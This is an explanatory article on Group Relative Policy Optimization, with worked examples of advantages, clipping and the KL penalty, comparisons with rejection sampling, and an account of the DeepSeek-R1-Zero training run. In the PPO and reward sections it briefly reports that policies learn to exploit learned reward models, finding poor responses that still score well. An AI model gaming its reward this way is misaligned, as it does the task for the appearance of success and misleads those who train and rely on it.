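# Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and how right-or-wrong rewards bring out step-by-step reasoning in language models

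## Language models, rewards and the problem GRPO was made to solve

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a method for training language models by reinforcement learning, which means learning from scores instead of examples. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in February 2024 to improve a fairly small model at mathematics. Eleven months later the company released DeepSeek-R1, a GRPO-trained model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) names R1 and OpenAI's o1 as the first models to succeed with large-scale training on answers that a program can check. GRPO simplifies an older algorithm and keeps most of its parts.

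### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, stopping when it picks a token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

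In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action in a given situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, written θ in the formulas below. Changing θ therefore changes which responses the model tends to produce.

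Training then repeatedly samples behaviour from the policy, scores it, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that at first switches its heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many attempts it learns a sensible rule. Language models differ from the thermostat in two ways. They usually receive one reward for the whole response instead of one after every action. Their policy also starts as a base model instead of behaving at random. A base model has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text, including a good deal of mathematics and code, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or earn rewards.

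### The policy gradient and the baseline

The adjustment step needs a direction in which to move the parameters. For a prompt *q* and a sampled response with tokens *o*₁ to *o*ₜ and so on up to the last token *T*, the policy gradient supplies one:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here π is the policy, and π(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₍<ₜ₎) is the probability it gives to token *t* after the prompt and all earlier tokens. The term with ∇ is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely. *R* is the reward for the response, and the baseline *b* is an estimate of the expected reward. 𝔼 is an average over responses the policy itself produces, which training estimates from a limited batch. The advantage, *R* − *b*, is how much better the response did than expected. The update makes the response's tokens more likely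 if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

With *b* set to zero, the formula would still give the right update on average, but individual updates would be noisier. Suppose the model already answers a prompt correctly every time, and each correct answer earns 1. Without a baseline, the update tries to make every sampled response more likely, so the parameters move toward whatever wording appeared in that batch. These changes cancel over an infinite number of samples, but not over eight. With a baseline of 1, the advantage is zero and the parameters stay where they are, as they should, because there is nothing left to learn from that prompt.

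Subtracting *b* leaves the average direction alone because probabilities must add up to one. Making one token more likely makes the others less likely, and if one averages the upward pushes over the policy's own choices, they cancel exactly:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Whatever *b* is, it multiplies zero, as long as it does not depend on the choice under evaluation.

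A toy example shows how a baseline reduces noise. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly, and starts at even odds. With no baseline, a right answer pushes the parameter up by 0.5 and a wrong answer leaves it unchanged, so the average push is 0.25. If the expected reward of 0.5 is subtracted as a baseline, a right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and pushes the parameter up by 0.25. A wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5, which is multiplied by a gradient of −0.5, so it also pushes the parameter up by 0.25. The average is the same, but the push no longer varies between samples. Real cases are rarely this clean, and the expected reward is not always the best baseline. In this example, it would add noise at a success rate of 0.9. Still, Lambert describes the usual improvement in the learning signal as substantial, and the need is greatest where rewards are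 sparse and most samples score either 0 or 1.

### Proximal Policy Optimization

GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017), and it later became a common choice for tuning language models. PPO adds several components to the plain policy gradient.

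The first is a critic, a second network that reads a response up to each token and predicts how much reward is still to come. This prediction is the baseline, and it changes from token to token, so the advantage does too. If the critic's estimate jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 after a certain line of algebra, the tokens in that line get the credit.

Generating responses is slow, so PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. PPO corrects for this difference with a probability ratio, ρ, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as training on the batch continues.

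Left alone, this reuse can wreck a policy, because the optimiser keeps pushing on the same few samples. PPO's answer is clipping. For each token with advantage *A* it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.12 and then goes flat, so the token earns no further gradient. If its advantage is negative, the objective goes flat at 0.08. Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, three runs each, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, because one task went so badly. Those policies were tiny networks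 with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the numbers are weak evidence about language models, but the recipe carried over.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further, but it does not bound the ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Updates driven by other tokens change the same parameters and can still move a clipped token's ratio past the clipping threshold.

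The last piece is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over text that the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to that of a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. When people use PPO on language models, they normally subtract a small multiple of that logarithm from the reward at every token. This penalizes the policy for moving away from where it started, whereas clipping compares it with its version from a few steps ago. The penalty is useful because the rewards often come from another network, which can misjudge unfamiliar text. If the policy moves far enough from ordinary text, it may find poor responses that still score well.

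### Two complaints about the critic

PPO in this form needs four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model that scores responses, and the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two objections to the critic.

One problem is that the critic takes a great deal of memory and computation, because it is typically about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. All of this is used to produce a baseline, which serves only to reduce noise.

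The critic is also hard to train well. PPO needs an accurate prediction at every token, but a reward model usually scores only the last token of a response. For a 500-token solution, the critic has to learn to predict the value at token 40 from a single score at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds that long reasoning makes this worse. A model that revises its work may contradict at token 5,000 what it wrote at token 1,000, so the early text is a poor guide to the final score.

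GRPO replaces the critic by drawing several responses to a prompt and using their average score as the baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. Shao and colleagues drew 64 responses per question. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions, and GRPO raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The drawback is that basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas a good critic would have led to different advantages for different tokens.

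Those gains show that training without a critic works, but not that it beats PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a later comparison of the two on MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning. The main argument for GRPO is therefore that it keeps one fewer large network in memory and has fewer settings to tune.

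### Chain of thought, from examples and from scores

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It became well known as a prompting technique. In 2022 Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt and found that large models would then write out their steps and solve more problems. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect the same year by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step." Neither technique changed the models' parameters, so the models could already produce useful reasoning but needed the right prompt to do it.

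Training can make the habit permanent. The older method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate solutions written by people by raising the probability of each token in them. A 300-token solution supplies 300 targets and shows exactly how to get from the question to the answer. But having people write solutions is expensive, and it ties the model to the quality of what they write. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them, so a model that imitates them gets no examples of those steps.

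Learning from a score requires only a problem and some way to judge the result. The model writes its own attempts and is never shown a better one, so the update can only make some of those attempts more likely and others less likely. Lambert describes the effect as turning behaviour that works occasionally in the base model into behaviour that works reliably. Fine-tuning on worked solutions usually passes over the data once or twice, while training on scores may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, with new attempts each time.

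### Kinds of reward, and how to count success

An outcome reward is one score for the whole response, given at its end. A process reward scores each reasoning step separately, so a bad step can lose credit even when the final answer is right. Either can come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements or whether a solution is correct.

A verifiable reward comes from a rule or program. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. It puts its final answer in a box, and a short script extracts the answer and checks whether it equals 77. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function against a set of tests. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, because there is no answer key and clarity and completeness count, so training on such prompts generally relies on a learned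 judge.

GRPO does not depend on verifiable rewards. Shao and colleagues used trained reward models and tried both outcome and process scores. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek instead combined GRPO with simple rules for scoring mathematics and code, partly because it had seen policies learn to exploit neural reward models over long training runs.

Judging the result of such training takes one more definition. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled responses to a problem is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a problem with success rate *p* and independent samples,

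$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@64. A model with a 5% success rate on every problem scores only 5% on pass@1, but about 96% on pass@64. The first is far more useful to someone who asks once, while the second can reach many more of the answers.

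A verifiable outcome reward of this kind carries at most one bit of information per response. It does not identify which lines helped or which were wrong, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. GRPO then spreads that one signal evenly over what may be thousands of tokens. Despite this limited feedback, a base model that DeepSeek trained this way came to write longer and longer responses in which it checked its own work and tried other approaches. The prompt told the model to reason first but not how, the only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the right tags, and the model had no worked solutions to copy during that training.

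## One GRPO update, worked through with numbers

GRPO training repeats a loop. Shao and colleagues draw a batch of prompts, freeze a copy of the current policy, and use that copy to sample *G* responses to each prompt. They score the responses, convert the scores into advantages, and take one or more gradient steps on the batch. Then they discard the responses and start again with the updated policy. In an iterative variant, an outer loop periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty measures drift from a more recent model.

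```
reference = copy of policy
for each step:
    draw a batch of prompts
    sampler = frozen copy of policy
    for each prompt:
        sample G responses from sampler
        R[i] = score of response i
        A[i] = (R[i] - mean(R)) / std(R)    # 0 if all scores are equal
    for each gradient step on this batch:
        for each token t of each response i:
            ratio  = policy prob of t / sampler prob of t
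            x      = reference prob of t / policy prob of t
            J[i,t] = min(ratio * A[i], clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * A[i])
                     - beta * (x - log(x) - 1)
        J = average of J[i,t] over each response's tokens,
            then over all responses
        change the policy's parameters to increase J
    every so often (optional): reference = copy of policy
```

### The objective

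In symbols, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}J_{i,t}\right]$$

where the contribution of a single token is

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(i,t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(i,t)},\qquad D_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\log x_{i,t}-1,\qquad x_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i,t)}{\pi_\theta(i,t)}$$

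Here (*i*, *t*) stands for the *t*-th token of the *i*-th response to a prompt, and each π is the probability of that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. π_θ is the probability under the policy in training, π_old under the frozen copy that sampled the response, and π_ref under the reference model. The probability ratio ρ compares π_θ with π_old, and *x* compares π_ref with π_θ. Â is the advantage, ε sets how far ρ can move before clipping takes effect, *D* estimates the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

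The inner sum averages over the *T*ᵢ tokens of response *i*, and the outer sum averages over the *G* responses in the group. The expectation 𝔼 averages over prompts and the responses the frozen copy produces. In a group of eight, each token of a 300-token response has a weight of 1/2,400. Later work disputes both this division by length and the division by the standard deviation in the advantage.

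GRPO computes a token's contribution almost as PPO does, with two changes. First, Â comes from the group instead of a critic. Second, PPO normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas Shao and colleagues put it directly into the objective to avoid complicating the advantage.

### Eight responses, two of them correct

In this example, the policy generates eight responses to the earlier prompt, which asks for the sum of all primes below 20. Two responses give the correct answer, 77. Three count 1 as a prime and get 78, two leave out 2 and get 75, and one includes 9 and gets 86. The checker gives the two correct responses a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

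The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Correct responses lie 0.75 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.75^2+6\times0.25^2}{8}}=\sqrt{0.1875}=0.433$$

Dividing each distance by 0.433 gives an advantage of +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. Across the two correct and six wrong responses, the advantages sum to zero. All tokens in a response share its advantage, so if a correct response contains a false start that the model later abandons, the tokens of the false start also get +1.73.

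Published numbers can differ slightly from these because some definitions use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G*. *SPPO* (2026) uses this version, which would make the advantages in this group +1.62 and −0.54. For groups of eight, it multiplies every advantage by 0.94, which is much like lowering the learning rate by 6%.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the response being evaluated. The group mean does depend on it, because it includes that response's own score, but this is harmless because it only scales the average update by a constant. For a correct response in this group, the mean of the other seven scores is 1/7, so the advantage against the others alone would be 6/7, or 0.857. Multiplying by 7/8 gives 0.75, the same number as before. Lambert shows that, for every response in every group,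 subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the others and multiplying the result by (*G* − 1)/*G*. Dividing by σ, which also depends on the scores, does change what the training maximises.

### The general form

The arithmetic simplifies when every reward is 0 or 1. Write *p* for the share of correct responses in the group, which is the group's own estimate of the success rate. The mean is *p*. A share *p* of the responses lies 1 − *p* above it and a share 1 − *p* lies *p* below it, so the variance is

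$$\sigma^2=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Dividing the two distances by σ gives

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
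| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, seven times that of a correct response in a group where seven succeed. The formula gives the rare success more weight because a correct answer to a problem the model usually fails provides more information about what works than another correct answer to a problem it usually solves. When seven of the eight attempts succeed, the lone failure gets −2.65 and each success gets only +0.38. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same expressions and notes that *p* times the positive advantage equals (1 − *p*) times the size of the negative one, and that both products equal σ.

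A weakness of this weighting is that, on a hard problem, it also gives +2.65 to a response that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel. Training depends, over many groups, on correct answers coming from good steps more often than from such accidents.

The largest push on a single response does not mean the largest change from a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the total. Let *s* be the direction in parameter space that makes a given response more likely, and average it separately over the correct and the wrong responses. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the group's update is exactly

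$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}})$$

The update moves the policy toward what the correct responses have in common and away from what the wrong ones have in common, and σ scales the move. σ is 0.331 when one response in eight is correct and 0.5 when four are. Other things equal, an evenly split group therefore produces the strongest update, but it is only 1.5 times as large as the update from a group with one correct response. Without the division by the standard deviation, the scale would be σ², which is 0.109 for one correct response and 0.25 for four, so the update from the evenly split group would be 2.3 times as large.

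We can apply this update to the toy policy from the previous section, whose single parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer. For that policy, the difference in the brackets equals 1, so the update is σ. If the success rate starts at 25%, two of eight responses are correct, and the step size is 1, the log-odds rise by σ = 0.433, from −1.10 to −0.67, and the success rate rises to 34%. A real language model has billions of parameters and a far smaller step size, so one update changes its success rate on a prompt much less.

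### Groups in which every score is the same

If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the formula divides zero by zero. Many programs add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly zero. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) writes out the algorithm this way. Other programs mask or skip the prompt, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Either way, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. With the added constant, the KL term can still pull the policy toward the reference model if β is above zero.

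How often this happens depends on how well the problems match the model's ability, and each such group wastes the compute used to generate *G* responses. Ignoring groups with no correct response may still help, though. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with a plain policy gradient that scored answers +1 or −1 and used no baseline, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with each. The plain method makes every response in an all-wrong group less likely, although the group contains no example of a correct one. GRPO averaged 56.3% on three mathematics benchmarks and the plain method 53.9%. Changing one component at a time showed that most of the difference came from dropping the all-wrong groups, and that the normalisation by itself had little effect.

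### Clipping at 0.2

After the first gradient step on a batch, the policy no longer matches the frozen copy, and the probability ratios begin to move. Suppose a token in one of the two correct responses has reached a ratio of 1.3, so that the policy now finds it 30% more likely than when it was sampled. With ε = 0.2, the two terms inside the minimum are

$$1.3\times1.73=2.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad1.2\times1.73=2.08$$

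The minimum is 2.08. Small changes to the parameters don't change this value, so the token contributes no further gradient until the ratio falls back below 1.2.

For a token in a wrong response with a ratio of 0.7, the two terms are 0.7 × −0.58 = −0.40 and 0.8 × −0.58 = −0.46. The second is lower, so the minimum is −0.46, and again small changes in the ratio do not affect it. The policy has already made the token 30% less likely, and making it even less likely would not raise the objective.

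Clipping has no effect when the ratio has moved the wrong way. If the token in the correct response had fallen to a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term would be 1.21 and the clipped term 1.39. The objective takes the minimum, 1.21, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back up. A token in a wrong response with a ratio of 1.3 also keeps its full gradient, because the unclipped term, −0.75, is lower than the clipped term, −0.69. Updates from other responses can easily move a ratio the wrong way, because all tokens share the same parameters.

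Clipping can take effect only from the second gradient step on a batch, so a run that takes one step per batch never clips. On the first step, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1, which is well inside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The gradient of ρ at that point equals the gradient of the token's log-probability, so the update reduces to the ordinary policy gradient with group-based advantages, plus the KL term.

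Many runs make only one update per batch of samples. Shao and colleagues did this, and it is the default in TRL, a popular open-source training library, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists a default of one pass per batch for another library, along with a clipping value of 0.2. The clipping value has no effect in these setups unless someone increases the number of updates per batch. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common.

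In practice, the program that generates text quickly is usually separate from the one that computes gradients, and the two round numbers differently. So even at the first step, the same parameters can give a token slightly different probabilities in each. Hugging Face notes that this mismatch biases the update and can destabilise training. TRL corrects for it with a second ratio, separate from ρ, that compares the two programs' probabilities.

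### The KL penalty on one token

Suppose the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2. Then *x* = 0.5, and

$$D=0.5-\log 0.5-1=0.5+0.693-1=0.193$$

At β = 0.04, the value that Shao and colleagues used, the penalty subtracts 0.0077 from the token's part of the objective. If the two probabilities were swapped, *x* would be 2 and *D* would be 0.307. If they were equal, *D* would be zero.

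The simplest estimate of KL divergence is −log *x*, the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference's. It is correct on average, but it gives +0.693 for the first token and −0.693 for the second, so it can be negative on a small sample, while a true KL divergence never is. Adding *x* − 1 fixes this, because log *x* is never larger than *x* − 1. It also leaves the average unchanged, because averaging *x* over the policy's own choices gives the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is one, so *x* − 1 averages to zero. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution in question. In GRPO this holds on the first gradient step and only roughly afterwards, since the responses come from the frozen copy.

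The penalty's gradient matters more than its size, and the two behave differently. In the gradient Shao and colleagues derived for the first step, each token's push is its advantage plus β(*x* − 1). For the token with *x* = 0.5 in a correct response, that is 1.73 − 0.02 = 1.71, so the penalty barely changes the push. Because *x* cannot fall below zero, the pull back on a sampled token never exceeds 0.04, however much more likely the policy makes that token.

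The penalty pulls much harder on tokens that the policy has suppressed. In a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty balances the push from the advantage when *x* is about 15, meaning the token is about 15 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model. At this setting, the penalty therefore does little to stop training from reinforcing tokens but strongly resists eliminating them. TRL now sets β to zero by default, and its documentation cites several runs that did well without the penalty.

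### The first run

Shao and colleagues first applied GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had already been trained on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, sampled 64 responses to each, and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. The learning rate was one millionth and the batch size was 1,024. If that batch size counts responses, each update covered 16 questions. One pass over all the questions would have required about 9.2 million responses, which gives an idea of how much sampling GRPO needs to avoid training a critic.

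Accuracy rose to 51.7% on MATH and also improved on benchmarks that had no questions in the reinforcement learning data. For example, it rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems. These gains were in ordinary accuracy, and pass@*k* did not improve.

This first use of GRPO took graded, not binary, scores from a reward model that the researchers trained from their 7-billion-parameter base model. Rules were used only indirectly, to check answers when building the reward model's training data. Shao and colleagues valued the graded scores because they let the update distinguish a strong response from an acceptable one.

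With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences, which the closed form doesn't show. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.31, and the advantages are +1.30, +0.65, −0.97 and −0.97, which seems reasonable. But suppose four responses are all wrong, and the reward model scores them 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09. The standard deviation is now 0.007, so the best response gets an advantage of +1.41 and the worst gets −1.41. Differences of a hundredth, quite possibly noise in the reward model, have produced advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers. A rule that gave all four a score of 0 would have produced no update.

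A learned reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change, so it needs retraining, unlike a checker that compares final answers. To address this, Shao and colleagues tested the iterative variant. After each round they trained the reward model further on responses from the latest policy, mixed in 10% of older data, and reset the reference model. Two rounds improved the results, with most of the gain in the first.

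### What rejection sampling leaves out

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to learn from the same scores. The model answers each prompt several times, a checker keeps the correct responses, and ordinary fine-tuning raises their probability. In the group of eight, the two solutions that reach 77 would each get a weight of 1 and the other six would get 0, whereas GRPO gives each correct solution +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rejection sampling lowers the probability of wrong responses only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to one.

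If the responses are fresh samples from the current policy, weights of 1 and 0 give exactly the policy gradient with a baseline of zero, which has the same average direction as the version with a baseline. Davis and Recht extend this result to a family of methods with right-or-wrong rewards. For any one prompt, leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, each method's average update points toward a higher success rate. The methods differ in how much weight they give each prompt.

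They express this as the function of the success rate *p* that each method climbs. The plain policy gradient climbs *p* itself. Rejection sampling climbs roughly log *p* if it averages over each prompt's correct responses instead of adding them up. GRPO climbs roughly 2 arcsin √*p*. The slope of the function is the weight that a prompt gets, and for large groups the weights are:

| Success rate | Plain policy gradient | Rejection sampling, averaged per prompt | GRPO |
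|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 4.6 |

GRPO thus gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost never solves and to those it almost always solves. Davis and Recht see no principled reason to prefer one of these functions to another. All of them reach their maximum when the model answers every prompt correctly, so the choice matters only for the path of training and for models that cannot get everything right.

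Simple versions of rejection sampling train on every correct response, which fills the training data with easy problems. A prompt with one correct response supplies one example, while a prompt with seven supplies seven. A prompt whose eight responses are all correct supplies eight, although GRPO would learn nothing from it. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to judge code, found that this led to overfitting on easy prompts. Keeping at most five correct responses per prompt raised the score from 51.2 to 67.2.

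If the average direction is the same, rejection sampling on fresh responses should perform nearly as well as GRPO, and it did in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. Their basic version, which drew new responses from the current policy in every round, averaged 52.3% on the three benchmarks. Adding PPO's probability ratio and clipping raised this to 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-instruct, the same two methods averaged 27.6% and 28.4%. Rejection sampling improved faster over the first 100 to 200 rounds, but GRPO overtook it later, after the rejection-sampling policy had begun producing nearly the same responses each time. Making some responses less likely seems to help mainly by slowing this loss of variety.

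The argument fails when the responses are old. The current policy may rarely write a response that was typical of the initial model, and fine-tuning on such a response no longer follows the policy gradient. Shao and colleagues saw this effect in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rejection sampling from the current policy did about as well early in training as rejection sampling done once from the initial model, but clearly better later. GRPO did better still, but it used graded scores from a reward model as well as penalties for poor responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

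Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran a more controlled test. A 4-billion-parameter base model learned to solve generated puzzles, in which a range of integers is filtered and transformed and the answer is a count, sum or median. GRPO and rejection sampling used the same prompts and the same checker. Rejection sampling drew all its responses once, from the untrained model, and used the best of nine settings for each prompt set, while GRPO used a single untuned recipe. On a mix of easy and hard prompts, with 19,200 responses for each method, the model's score rose from 67.3% to 78.8% with GRPO and to 69.6% with rejection sampling.

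Hard problems accounted for most of GRPO's gain over the untrained model. Their share ranged from 56% when GRPO trained only on easy prompts to 85% when it trained on the mixed set. The untrained model solved 29% of the hard problems, the rejection-sampling models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. One reason may be that only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses that rejection sampling kept from the mixed set came from hard prompts. But removing the prompts that the untrained model always or never solved did not help rejection sampling, and GRPO led by 10.9 points on that reduced set.

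Chaudhry then drew new responses from the current policy for the second and third rounds of rejection sampling, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining gap cannot be attributed to the missing penalties, because GRPO drew fresh responses 300 times and the iterated version used only three sets. The experiment also covered only one kind of puzzle and one base model, with three runs per method. Still, this result and the near-tie that Xiong and colleagues found suggest that much of GRPO's lead over the simplest form of rejection sampling comes from training on responses from the current policy.

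With the KL penalty in place, repeating such updates raises the success rate only up to a point. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses an idealised version of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, in which each round finds the best possible policy for its objective. Under mild assumptions, the success rate settles at a fixed value higher than the reference model's.

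## The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run and what it showed

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025 with a first paper on how it trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller, peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September. The team skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the approaches the model tried.

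### The base model and the questions

The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. The model's pretraining text contained many worked solutions. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that, according to DeepSeek's researchers, the web pages in that text may have included output from OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such pages may already imitate some of the reasoning of OpenAI's models, which is one reason *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examines V3-Base as well as the training.

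*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an early outside study of DeepSeek's reasoning models, described R1-Zero's reinforcement learning training data as coming from unknown sources. DeepSeek added a description of the data during peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. The multiple-choice questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

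### The prompt and the two rewards

Every question went into the same short template. It described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the problem inside "think" tags and then gives the answer inside "answer" tags. The question came after this description, and the model continued the text.

DeepSeek gave equal weight to an accuracy reward for correct answers and a format reward for using the required tags. If each reward is 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the tags scores the same as a correct answer without them. So early in training, a group with no correct answers can still produce an update. If half of its responses use the tags, those responses get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

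Once every response uses the tags, the format reward has no further effect. Suppose all 16 responses are properly formatted and 4 are correct. The format reward raises the scores from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1, but it also raises the mean by 1, so the advantages are still +1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for incorrect ones.

### Settings and cost

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Responses per question | 16 |
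| Questions per update | 32 |
| Updates | 10,400 |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.001 |
| Reference model replaced | every 400 updates |
| Maximum response length | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from update 8,200 |

Each update therefore used 512 responses, and the whole run used about 5.3 million. DeepSeek sampled them in rounds of 8,192, split each round into 16 batches, and used each batch once. By the last batch of each round, the policy had changed 15 times since the responses were sampled, so clipping could take effect. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no clipping value for this run. For the first reinforcement learning stage of the later R1 model, DeepSeek set the clipping value ε to 10, which lets a token become 11 times as likely before clipping removes its gradient.

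The KL penalty was weak too, at one-fortieth of the strength Shao and colleagues had used. Because DeepSeek also kept replacing the reference model, the policy could move far from the base model, as long as it did so gradually.

The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or a little over a minute per update. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $202,000, excluding the much larger cost of pretraining V3-Base.

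### Accuracy

The main result is on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With majority voting, which samples several responses to each problem and takes the most common answer, the model reached 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems.

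R1-Zero's gain looks somewhat smaller when measured against a model with more conventional training instead of against its own starting score. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2% on this test, and R1-Zero nearly doubled that.

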